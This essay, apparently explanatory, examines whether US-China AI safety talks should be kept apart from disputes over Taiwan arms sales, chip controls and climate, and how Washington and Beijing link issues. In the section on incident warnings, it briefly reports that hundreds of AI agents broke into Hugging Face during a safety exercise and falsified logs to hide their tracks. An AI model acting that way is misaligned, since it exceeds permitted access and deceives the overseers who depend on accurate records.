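# Separating AI safety talks from the wider US–China relationship, or linking them to it

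## What it means to separate or link AI safety talks

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The United States named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China prefers the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments disagree about much else, including trade, advanced computer chips and, above all, Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms. If the White House approved a large sale of missiles and radars to Taiwan a week before US and Chinese officials were due to meet about AI accidents, should the meeting go ahead?

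The case for going ahead with the talks is that an AI accident is just as dangerous when relations are bad, and that a misread accident could do the most harm during a crisis over Taiwan. The case against is that if the offended side's officials attend as if nothing had happened, they give up one of their few ways, short of sanctions or force, to penalize the other side for the sale. American officials have mostly made the first argument and Chinese officials the second, though neither government has always been consistent.

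That same month, Beijing came close to testing whether AI talks could be kept separate from the wider relationship. Unnamed sources told the Japanese news agency Kyodo that China would cancel Xi Jinping's visit to Washington if the United States first approved any new arms sale to Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). The two presidents launched the AI dialogue during that visit, on 24 September, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes. Kyodo's account does not mention AI, but a sale in early September could still have stopped the AI talks along with the state dinner and the tariff negotiations. Washington approved no sale and Xi came, so it remains unknown whether Beijing would have cancelled.

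### Compartmentalization and linkage

Compartmentalization means keeping talks on one subject going regardless of disputes on others. It suits functional cooperation, which is practical work on a defined problem such as climate, drugs, accidents at sea or AI incidents. Linkage means making progress or contact on one subject depend on what happens on another. Talks stay separate only as long as both governments agree to keep them separate, because either government can link them to another subject on its own.

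Linkage comes in three forms.

- *Linkage as bargain*: one side gives something on subject A in return for something on subject B. In 2025 Washington lowered a tariff on Chinese goods in return for Chinese action against the chemicals that go into fentanyl, a synthetic opioid.
- *Linkage as punishment*: one side stops talks on subject A because of the other's conduct on subject B. In August 2022 Beijing suspended climate, military and other channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.
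- *Linkage as precondition*: one side says talks on subject A need a better overall relationship first. In 2021 Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told the American climate envoy John Kerry that the two countries could not separate climate cooperation from the rest of their relations.

In the case of the arms sale, a bargain might have Beijing agree to a date for the AI meeting if Washington held the missiles back for some months. As punishment, Beijing would cancel the meeting once the sale went through. Under a precondition, Beijing would decline to set a date until American conduct on Taiwan, and perhaps on chips and tariffs, had improved.

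They also end differently. A bargain ends when both sides have delivered, and it can leave them cooperating more than before. Punishment has no set end, so the side that walked out has to decide when to stop, and the other side has to guess. The end of a precondition is even less clear, because the government that sets it also judges whether relations have improved enough.

### Rejecting one form and practising another

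A government can denounce linkage in one form and use it in another. On 4 December 2026 Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that China opposed politicising economic, trade and technological questions and stretching security to cover them. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported the remark in *China se opone a politizar la tecnología tras comparecencia de Huang* (2026). It came a day after the head of the chipmaker Nvidia testified in the US Senate about chips reaching China despite American controls. Guo was arguing for separation, but less than three months earlier, if Kyodo's sources were right, Beijing had been ready to call off a summit with tariffs on its agenda because of weapons for Taiwan. Chinese officials would see no contradiction, because Taiwan stands first among what Beijing calls its core interests, which it says it will not trade, and chips do not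 have that rank. Guo's remark therefore does not mean that Beijing would leave AI talks alone after an arms sale.

Washington is also inconsistent. Its officials present the AI dialogue as worth having on its own merits. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a meeting of the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from risk and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. But President Trump had spent months treating arms sales to Taiwan as something to trade. After meeting Xi in May, he called a stalled package of about $14 billion a good "bargaining chip" and said he was holding it in "abeyance", according to CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election*. He was suggesting linkage as a bargain, even though the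 US usually argues for separation and Taiwan is the one subject Beijing says it will not bargain over.

The delay alone is weaker evidence than Trump's words. NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* reported that Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said the administration had "many factors" to consider, including the war in the Middle East. The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official* reported that the American ambassador to China, David Perdue, said Trump had made no change in Taiwan policy. Trump's remark is good evidence that he was willing to deal, but not that he had struck a deal or that AI was part of one.

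Evidence about one form of linkage is also a poor guide to the others. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's commerce ministry then threatened countermeasures. Yet three days after the new rules Xi received Trump in Shenzhen with unusual warmth, and the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China did not retaliate in the AI talks for the chip restrictions, at least not that week. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted by the newspaper, thought Beijing was holding back because it saw Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls.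 If she is right, the restraint was tactical, and we can infer almost nothing from it about what Beijing would do over Taiwan. The $14 billion package was still waiting in mid-November, so the AI talks had not yet faced the shock that the opening question describes.

Mentioning two subjects together does not link them. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to do the "right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations, and he also asked for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Reuters' summary of the Chinese readout in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Neither request was a condition of the other. Guo had come slightly closer to linking them in September, when he called communication on AI "integral to" the vision of a constructive and stable relationship, in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through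 inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That wording places the AI dialogue inside the wider relationship. Beijing could one day cite that as a reason to suspend the dialogue, but the wording does not commit it to anything.

### What the talks could cover

Incident warnings are the most concrete item. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Agents have already done this to third parties. In the summer of 2026, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs. Triolo said that for a warning system to work, each government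 must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and each needs technical staff to run the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would set the threshold at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson added that both leaders should be told quickly if an incident touched nuclear command systems.

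Companies and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for doing so. Officials could compare testing methods without handing over the models, although even this is sensitive.

A third subject is human control of weapons. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, which it uses to mean AI in general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also includes a slightly different account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not single out military decisions. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according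 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations anyway.

Another risk is misuse by third parties, such as criminals or terrorists who use a capable model for hacking or making weapons. Sisson divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, and a deliberate attack might not come from either government. A warning line would serve a second purpose here, because a government whose networks are under attack will want to know quickly whether its rival is responsible.

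Most of this would be a risk-reduction arrangement, an agreement that aims to prevent accidents and misreadings but does not limit weapons or capabilities. A binding rule on military decisions would go further.

### Why AI is harder to isolate than climate

Climate has been the usual model for separate talks. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it, and a government that explains how it counts its emissions reveals little of military use. Climate diplomacy does involve commercial disputes, such as those over solar panels and electric cars, but they are about who sells the equipment.

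In AI safety talks, the United States and China discuss a technology they are also competing over. The United States maintains chip controls, which restrict exports of advanced AI chips and remote access to them, to stay ahead of China in AI. Liao told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to speed up their decisions and act faster than an adversary. An American official who explains to a Chinese counterpart how to test a model for dangerous hacking skill also reveals something about how well American models hack. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials see an advantage in this kind of exchange because the talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a decent argument for the United States to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say very little. Triolo thought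 an incident line could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

The same people also handle both subjects. Bessent speaks for the AI dialogue, and his department helped draft the latest chip curbs. In the interview in which he reported the agreement on military AI, he also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, without details, and told the same press conference that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said there that "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told that newspaper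 that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Cui's description seems fair, and separation would therefore require China to help make safe a technology that the United States is trying to stop it from mastering.

### Taiwan and the arms sales

Beijing regards Taiwan as part of its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's elected government rejects the claim and says that only the island's people can decide their future. In 1979 the United States broke off formal relations with Taipei to recognise Beijing, and Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, under which Washington supplies the island with arms for its self-defence. The act sets no timetable or quantities, so a president can delay a package for a long time without openly abandoning the policy. This makes it possible to use the $14 billion sale as a bargaining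 chip. The package includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and a 360-degree air defence radar.

China responds to each US arms sale to Taiwan because Beijing sees it as a foreign power arming a part of China against its own government. Beijing also points to a 1982 joint communiqué in which Washington said it intended to reduce these sales gradually. The administration must notify Congress of large sales, which makes them public, so silence from Beijing could be taken as consent. China may respond only with protests and sanctions on arms manufacturers, or its response may also affect talks on other subjects.

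### Timeline, 2006 to 2026

- 2006: Washington and Beijing open the Strategic Economic Dialogue, the start of a series of regular high-level dialogues.
- August 2022: Beijing cancels or suspends eight channels after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva for their first government talks on AI risk.
- July 2024: Beijing suspends talks on nuclear arms control over US arms sales to Taiwan.
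- 30 October 2025: Trump and Xi reach a one-year truce on export controls in Busan, South Korea, which ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) outlines.
- December 2025: the Trump administration announces $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, the largest package until then.
- May 2026: at a summit in Beijing the two sides agree to a new round of AI safety talks.
- September 2026: officials hold a first AI session within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026); the presidents then launch the AI dialogue in Washington.
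- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, three days after the new US rules on remote access to chips.
- 14–15 December 2026: the two are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026).

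## The American case for keeping global-risk talks separate

On 27 January 2021, a week after Joe Biden took office, a reporter asked his climate envoy, John Kerry, how he would get China to negotiate when relations were so poor. Kerry named some of the disputes, including intellectual property theft and the South China Sea, and promised that they would "never be traded for anything that has to do with climate". He called climate a "critical standalone issue" and said it was urgent to "find a way to compartmentalize" (White House briefing transcript, 2021).

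Ward (2021), in *Kerry Promises US Climate Change Diplomacy Won't Weaken China Policy*, reported for the news site Vox that many Americans feared Kerry would make "unsavory concessions" to China for the sake of climate progress. Kerry was telling them that Washington would not trade concessions for Chinese cooperation, and telling Beijing not to demand any. He could keep his own promise, but he could not make Beijing cooperate on those terms, and Wang Yi rejected them later that year.

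Kerry's "standalone" approach to climate still came with a condition. According to the Asia Society, he also wanted China to do more to cut emissions within the decade, because he saw no point in cooperating just to be seen cooperating. Asking for climate action in return for climate action is ordinary negotiation, and a government can do it while keeping the talks separate from other issues.

In July 2021 Kerry's senior adviser, Jonathan Pershing, defended the position in a harder case, that of solar-grade silicon. Much of the world's supply comes from Xinjiang, a region in western China where the US government says factories use the forced labour of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Beijing denies this. CNN's *The US and China can't get along* reported that Pershing told American lawmakers the climate talks had so far avoided such topics, and that climate and human rights were "things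 we distinguish, and we can separate out".

Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, made this separation a general doctrine in a speech on 26 May 2022 (text published by the USC US-China Institute). He said, "No country should withhold progress on existential transnational issues because of bilateral differences," and that China should take part "not as a favor to us or anyone else". He said the United States would tighten export controls and keep arming Taiwan while working with Beijing on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and drugs.

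A second argument was about preventing war. Biden had told Xi in November 2021 that the two countries needed "commonsense guardrails", meaning regular contact that would keep their competition from turning into conflict. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, repeated the point to Wang Yi in Bangkok in January 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024). A few days later he explained the policy in Washington, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*. He said the administration had used meetings to explain its chip controls and had not given them up to improve relations. He called contact between the two militaries "critical at all times, but especially in times of tension". He had no interest in "dialogue just for dialogue's sake" and wanted only a few working-level channels on carefully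 chosen subjects.

### The reasoning, step by step

Put together, the American argument goes like this.

1. Climate change, a pandemic or a serious AI accident would hurt both countries.
2. A government that helps prevent the harm is therefore protecting itself, and does the other no favour.
3. So neither government should demand a price for taking part, or stay away as a penalty.
4. Contact is worth most when relations are worst, because governments are then most likely to misread each other.

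The claim of shared harm is the safest of these, though it is less safe for AI than for climate. Chinese officials seem to worry about AI. In September 2026 China's spy chief wrote that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official thought the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). But a threat to the Party's control would not worry Washington. Bessent told CNBC in November that the attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, a worry that a Chinese official would be unlikely to share. The two governments have a shorter list of fears in common, such as agents that break into computer systems without orders, or the risk Bessent cited in May, according to Semafor's *Debatable*,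 that "nonstate actors" might get hold of powerful models.

Whether prevention is a favour depends on who pays for it and who benefits. When China closes a coal plant, it pays and the whole world benefits, so each country has some reason to wait for the others to act. Kerry partly conceded this when he said that the United States could cut its emissions to zero tomorrow without solving the problem. A cut in emissions is therefore partly a favour, despite what Blinken said. A warning about an AI incident is much less of a favour. If an American company's agents got loose in Chinese networks, a prompt call from Washington would help Beijing defend itself, and it would help Washington too, because Beijing might otherwise take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The American argument therefore fits the AI incident channel better than it fits climate, the subject for which Kerry first made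 it.

Unequal fear of the risk is a bigger problem for the argument that talks should be separate. In a made-up example, a set of joint precautions places a burden of 4 on each government, counting money, effort and lost secrecy. Washington values the added safety at 10 and Beijing values it at 3, so Washington gains 6 and Beijing loses 1. Beijing really would be doing Washington a favour by taking part, and would want at least 1 in return. Compensation worth between 1 and 6 would leave both better off than no agreement, but Kerry's promise never to trade would rule it out.

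Now suppose Beijing values the safety at 5. Both sides gain, Washington by 6 and Beijing by 1, so neither needs compensation. But if the talks end, Beijing loses only 1 while Washington loses 6. Beijing will walk out if protesting an arms sale is worth more than 1 to it. Showing that both governments would suffer from the harm is therefore not enough. The argument works only if they fear it about equally, or at least enough that neither is willing to leave.

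Even if both governments fear the risk equally, the rule against withholding cooperation only describes how they ought to act. Beijing can still stay away from talks that serve its own interests, just as workers give up their wages to strike if they think the employer will lose more. Ignoring Blinken's statement carried no penalty, and ten weeks after his speech Beijing broke off the climate talks along with the military ones.

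The argument from bad relations is sound for some kinds of contact and weak for others. If a climate working group stops for six months over Taiwan, the two countries can hold most of the missed meetings later. If a military phone line goes dead for the same six months, they may not have it when they need it. The AI incident channel resembles the phone line. An exchange of methods for testing models is more like the working group, so Washington would find it harder to argue that the exchange must continue during a crisis. Sullivan also did not address the fact that bad relations raise the value of a walkout, since missing a meeting during a crisis sends a much stronger signal than missing a routine one in a calm year.

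### Bessent and the former officials

The Trump administration uses little of Biden's vocabulary, but it makes a similar claim about AI. After Shenzhen, CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could agree with China to limit military AI while trying to win the race. He answered that these were "two very different" matters (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He said the rule that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

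Bessent is right in one respect, because either country can keep a person in charge of its major operations whatever chips it owns, so the rule does not depend on who is ahead. But waiting for a human gives up some of the speed that armed forces want from AI. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Frudd mentions the plan in the same article. The command may operate under human control, but the two militaries are competing in the field that the rule covers, and each will wonder whether the other is following it.

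Six months earlier, in May, Bessent had given a different account, saying that the two countries could have a "wholesome" dialogue on AI because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). If Washington talks because it is ahead, a Chinese advance would remove its reason for talking. A Chinese official might also conclude that the dialogue exists to preserve the American lead. Bessent was more careful in his prepared remarks of 10 November, warning that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

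Kerry's promise not to trade had a counterpart in the September 2026 trade talks, when US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that Washington had taken all national-security export controls "off the table". Beijing was surprisingly willing to go along. Its foreign ministry listed eight results of the summit, including the AI dialogue, but did not mention chip controls, as The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reported. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the newspaper an explanation that does not depend on separation having worked. Xi used to raise the controls regularly with Biden, he said, and the biggest change since then is China's confidence in making its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expects the foreign share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. If Chan is right, Beijing kept quiet because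 it cared less about chips than it used to, and its silence is weak evidence of how it would treat the AI dialogue in a dispute over something it cared about more.

The former officials who value the talks for what they reveal about Chinese AI have a more self-interested reason to keep talking. One of them, Jeannette Chu, was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She told an Asia Society audience in July 2026 that dialogue on AI was "self-preservation", because a country that shuts itself out cannot understand its rival's weaknesses, let alone exploit them. As Chow summarised the former officials' view, the talks would serve American security even if they were held only for the sake of dialogue, a purpose Kerry and Sullivan had both rejected.

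Chu's argument does not require both sides to fear AI equally. Even if Beijing had no fear of AI, Washington would still learn something by attending the talks. But the argument gives only Washington a reason to attend, and Beijing would need a similar one. The talks could survive on this basis if each side believed it learned more than it gave away, which is possible because both might underestimate how much they reveal.

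### American objections

Some Americans think this eagerness turns talks into a reward that Beijing can grant or withhold. Their best example is the summer of 2023, when Blinken, Kerry, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo all travelled to China within three months. Critics complained that the visits went only one way. House Republicans accused Kerry of being soft on China as he prepared to leave, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Sullivan replied that the trips opened a two-way exchange. Senior Chinese officials came to the United States that autumn, and Biden and Xi met in November at Woodside, California.

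Sullivan counted three main results from Woodside: renewed cooperation against drugs, renewed contact between the militaries, and a new dialogue on AI. By his own account, Beijing had frozen the first two, so Washington mostly regained channels it had already had, after months of cabinet-level travel. That supports the critics, but Sullivan got the channels back without loosening export controls, and the AI dialogue was new. I think the outcome justified the effort in the circumstances, but it gave Beijing no reason to conclude that closing a channel has serious consequences for China.

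The other common objection is that officials who want talks will go easy on everything else. Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, raised this objection with Kerry at a hearing in May 2021. "The problem is that it's intertwined," he said of climate and human rights, because so much solar equipment begins in Xinjiang. Kerry admitted that forced labour had entered the supply chain, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Warns Kerry CCP Human Rights Abuses Cannot be Compartmentalized*. PBS (2021) reported that he also told the committee the administration was considering sanctions.

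On 24 June the administration blocked a Xinjiang maker of polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels (Center for a New American Security, CNAS, 2021). The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the ban but complained that the administration was letting other companies off for the same abuses. It predicted that a policy of confronting and engaging China at once would become "hopelessly entangled in contradictions". The ban disproves the claim that climate talks made Washington drop the issue, but it does not show whether Washington would have gone further without them.

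When Kerry visited China that September, Chinese leaders complained to him about the solar sanctions. He replied that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon or tool" and said afterwards that he could only pass their complaints on to Biden and Blinken, according to MarketBeat's *Advocates fear US weighing climate vs human rights on China* (2021). An envoy with no power over sanctions cannot trade them away, which is a simple and rather effective safeguard. The AI dialogue lacks it, because Bessent's department wrote the November chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He has not used that position to soften the controls so far, but he is better placed to do so than Kerry was.

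Others object more to China as a partner than to separate talks. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor in May 2026 that AI talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, so the disagreement does not follow party lines. Senior administration officials doubted in September that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement, the Los Angeles Times reported. That doubt is a strong objection to a treaty limiting what models can do, but a much weaker one to a warning line, which either government can use without trusting the other's promises.

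### When Washington does the linking

The United States has often made contact with China depend on Chinese conduct in other areas. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, had a clause added to the law that funds NASA. The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA certifies that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involves no Chinese officials whom Washington has found to be directly involved in human rights abuses. The human rights test uses linkage as a precondition, which Pershing told lawmakers the government could do without. The ban still allows some contact, and in early 2021 NASA exchanged orbital data with China's space agency to keep their spacecraft from colliding around Mars.

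The Pentagon used linkage as punishment in May 2018, when it withdrew China's invitation to RIMPAC, a large multinational naval exercise that the United States hosts around Hawaii every two years. China had taken part in 2014 and 2016. The Pentagon cited the missiles and other military equipment that China had placed on disputed islands in the South China Sea. That summer Congress barred China from future exercises until the Pentagon could certify that Beijing had stopped reclaiming land in the area, removed its weapons and shown four years of steadier behaviour.

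Defenders of Kerry's position could reply that space science and naval exercises are privileges, whereas his argument was about dangers to both countries. This reply is partly convincing, although navies that train together may be less likely to collide, and it does not apply to the balloon incident.

In early February 2023, Blinken was about to visit Beijing to keep communication open after a bad year when a Chinese surveillance balloon appeared over Montana. Beijing called it a weather airship that had blown off course. Blinken postponed the trip, saying that the balloon had undermined its purpose and that he would go when conditions allowed. He went in June. By the administration's own reasoning, a visit would have been most useful when tension was high. Blinken had domestic reasons to stay home, since Congress was furious and the balloon was still overhead, but a Chinese foreign minister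 would also have domestic reasons to stay home after an arms sale to Taiwan. In his prepared remarks a year later, Sullivan mentioned the balloon and the channels Beijing had frozen, but not the visit Washington had postponed.

On 4 February, just after an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. Within two days, the United States had called off a diplomatic visit in protest and tried to use a military line because of the same incident. This is more consistent than it looks if the principle is only that governments may cancel visits but should always take each other's calls.

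## Beijing's position that cooperation depends on the whole relationship

Beijing answered Kerry's promise the next day. At a foreign ministry briefing on 28 January 2021, a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV quoted his pledge never to trade other disputes for climate progress and asked the spokesman, Zhao Lijian, to respond. Zhao said China was ready to cooperate on climate, but cooperation in specific areas was "closely linked with bilateral relations as a whole", "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill". He added that nobody should interfere in China's domestic affairs and then expect its support (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, 2021).

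Kerry had meant his promise to reassure Americans. To Beijing, it meant that helping on climate would earn China nothing elsewhere.

### The Tianjin lists and the oasis

CGTN's *China to U.S.: Tackling climate change is shared responsibility* (2021) reports that on 21 July Zhao again asked Washington to create favourable conditions for cooperation. Within a week Chinese officials had spelled out those conditions. When Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, visited Tianjin, Vice Foreign Minister Xie Feng handed her two lists. In the "List of U.S. Wrongdoings that Must Stop", China called on Washington to unconditionally lift visa restrictions on Communist Party members and sanctions on Chinese officials. China also wanted Washington to stop suppressing Chinese companies and drop its request for Canada to extradite Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the technology company Huawei.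 The other list covered individual cases, such as Chinese students who had failed to get visas.

Beijing published only a summary of the two lists of grievances it gave the US. The Diplomat's *During Latest Exchange, China Presents US With 2 Lists of Grievances* (2021) compared them to the grievances China had sent Australia, which also left the other government to do all the work of repairing relations. Analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post were more hopeful. They thought Beijing was being pragmatic, and one called some of the demands "low-hanging fruit".

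During the same visit, Wang Yi gave Sherman three "bottom lines": the United States must not try to subvert China's political system, obstruct its development or infringe its sovereignty. Under the second, he urged Washington to remove its sanctions, high tariffs, "long-arm jurisdiction" (applying American law to conduct abroad) and "technology blockade", according to *Wang Yi* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Beijing had therefore included the removal of technology restrictions in its conditions more than a year before Washington introduced the current chip controls in October 2022.

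Kerry travelled to Tianjin that September for climate talks, and Wang spoke to him by video link. Wang said that the United States wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would "sooner or later" become desert too. He told Kerry that the "ball" was in the American court and asked for a response to the lists and bottom lines (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry*, 2021). Wang implied that climate cooperation could last for a while in a bad relationship, whereas Zhao's flower could not bloom in winter at all. Because Beijing could end the climate talks itself, Wang's forecast was also a warning. The Japan Institute of International Affairs (2023) interpreted his remarks as a bid for better overall relations by a government disappointed that Biden had continued a confrontational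 policy on trade and other matters.

Wang was milder and dropped most of his demands when he received Kerry in Beijing in July 2023, as the two countries revived the climate talks that had stopped after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. He called Kerry an "old friend", Hong Kong Free Press reported, and the official account mentioned the "huge potential" of climate cooperation without repeating the lists or the accusation of containment. But Wang still said that climate work could not "be separated from the overall environment" of relations, and he asked Washington to handle Taiwan properly, according to *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that China had explicitly resisted insulating the climate talks.

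### The case against separation

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xie Feng* (2021), Xie asked Sherman, "Do bad things and get good results. How is that ever possible?" Xie was indignant, but his point about incentives was reasonable. If China helps on climate or AI regardless of how Washington treats it, Washington has one less reason to treat it well. Cooperation also brings the other government political credit. A Global Times editorial of September 2021 argued that it was absurd for climate work to make the Biden administration look "righteous and reasonable" while it waged a "wide-scale crackdown" on China.

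This argument works only if withholding help changes American behaviour, but there is little sign that it did. Washington introduced the chip controls two months after Beijing suspended the climate talks. It might have done so anyway, but the suspension did not deter it.

A better argument is that separation lets Washington choose the agenda. In Zhao's account of the Tianjin meeting, the Americans sought help with climate change and the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, while the Chinese wanted changes on visas, sanctions and Meng. Under the rule Blinken later announced, the American requests count as "transnational issues", on which no country should withhold progress, but the Chinese requests are "bilateral differences" and can wait. Deciding which subjects belong in which group gives a government a considerable advantage before negotiations begin.

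The boundaries of a subject such as climate are also unclear. Climate cooperation involves supply chains and clean-energy technology, so it can advance only when relations as a whole are improving, according to Wu (2023), in *Senior Chinese officials talk to Kerry, 'show sincerity' on climate*. In *China-US climate cooperation requires mutual respect, amicable political environment*, Global Times complained that Washington asked China to take on more responsibility for the climate while shutting out its clean-energy products. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called this approach "two-faced" in Global Times' *China, US climate envoys meet in Davos amid tensions*. The complaint is stronger for AI, because Washington decides that testing models is a safety question and that chips are a security question, although Chinese laboratories need chips to build and test their models.

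Beijing also links subjects to the wider relationship or separates them from it as suits its interests. At the briefing where Zhao made his greenhouse remark, a reporter asked about the World Health Organization's mission to Wuhan to study the origins of Covid-19. Zhao wanted the scientists to work "free from any political disturbance", which meant keeping politics out of the subject on which China faced the most criticism. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, told the Global Times that September that Washington had "politicized the climate issue". His complaint implies that climate should be kept apart from politics, which contradicts the government policy he was defending.

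American officials often hope that working together on a practical problem will build trust, but in Beijing's view trust has to come first. USIP's *China and the United States*, which introduces an essay by a Chinese scholar, describes the same disagreement over climate and the Korean Peninsula. The scholar argues that the two countries will distrust each other and misread each other's intentions unless each respects the other's legitimate core interests.

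In AI talks, for example, American officials might ask how Chinese laboratories test a model for hacking skill. A Chinese official who thinks Washington wants to prevent accidents will treat this as a question about safety, but one who thinks Washington wants to hold China back will suspect spying. That suspicion would have some basis, given what former American officials hope to learn from the talks. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that low trust and Beijing's belief that the United States is trying to contain China were limiting cooperation on AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *قبل قمة ترمب وشي... واشنطن تقترح آلية لمخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

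Yet Chinese officials do not always make trust a condition for talking. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman* (2021), Wang told Sherman at Tianjin that the two sides should use "constant dialogues" to remove misunderstanding and avoid misjudgment. On that view, governments need trust to cooperate, but they use dialogue to cope when they lack it. The AI incident channel ought to count as dialogue, since its purpose is to avoid misjudgment. But Beijing has not reliably kept to this distinction, and in August 2022 it called off military talks that had much the same purpose.

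### The working vocabulary

A 2011 Chinese government white paper lists six *core interests*: sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, national reunification (meaning Taiwan), the political system together with social stability, and the basic safeguards for economic and social development. The last is broad enough that Beijing could one day apply it to advanced chips. For now Beijing uses other terms; when Guo Jiakun criticised the new chip rules in November 2026, he promised to protect China's "legitimate rights and interests", according to the Global Times. If Chinese officials began to call access to chips a core interest, they would probably be much less willing to keep that dispute out of the AI talks.

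Beijing says the rest of the relationship rests on a *political foundation*. In practice, this means the one-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China, and three joint communiqués that the two governments issued between 1972 and 1982. The two governments disagree about this foundation because Washington has a similarly named one-China policy, which acknowledges the Chinese claim to Taiwan without endorsing it. In July 2023, Wang asked Kerry to respect the principle, and Kerry replied that the United States would stick to its policy.

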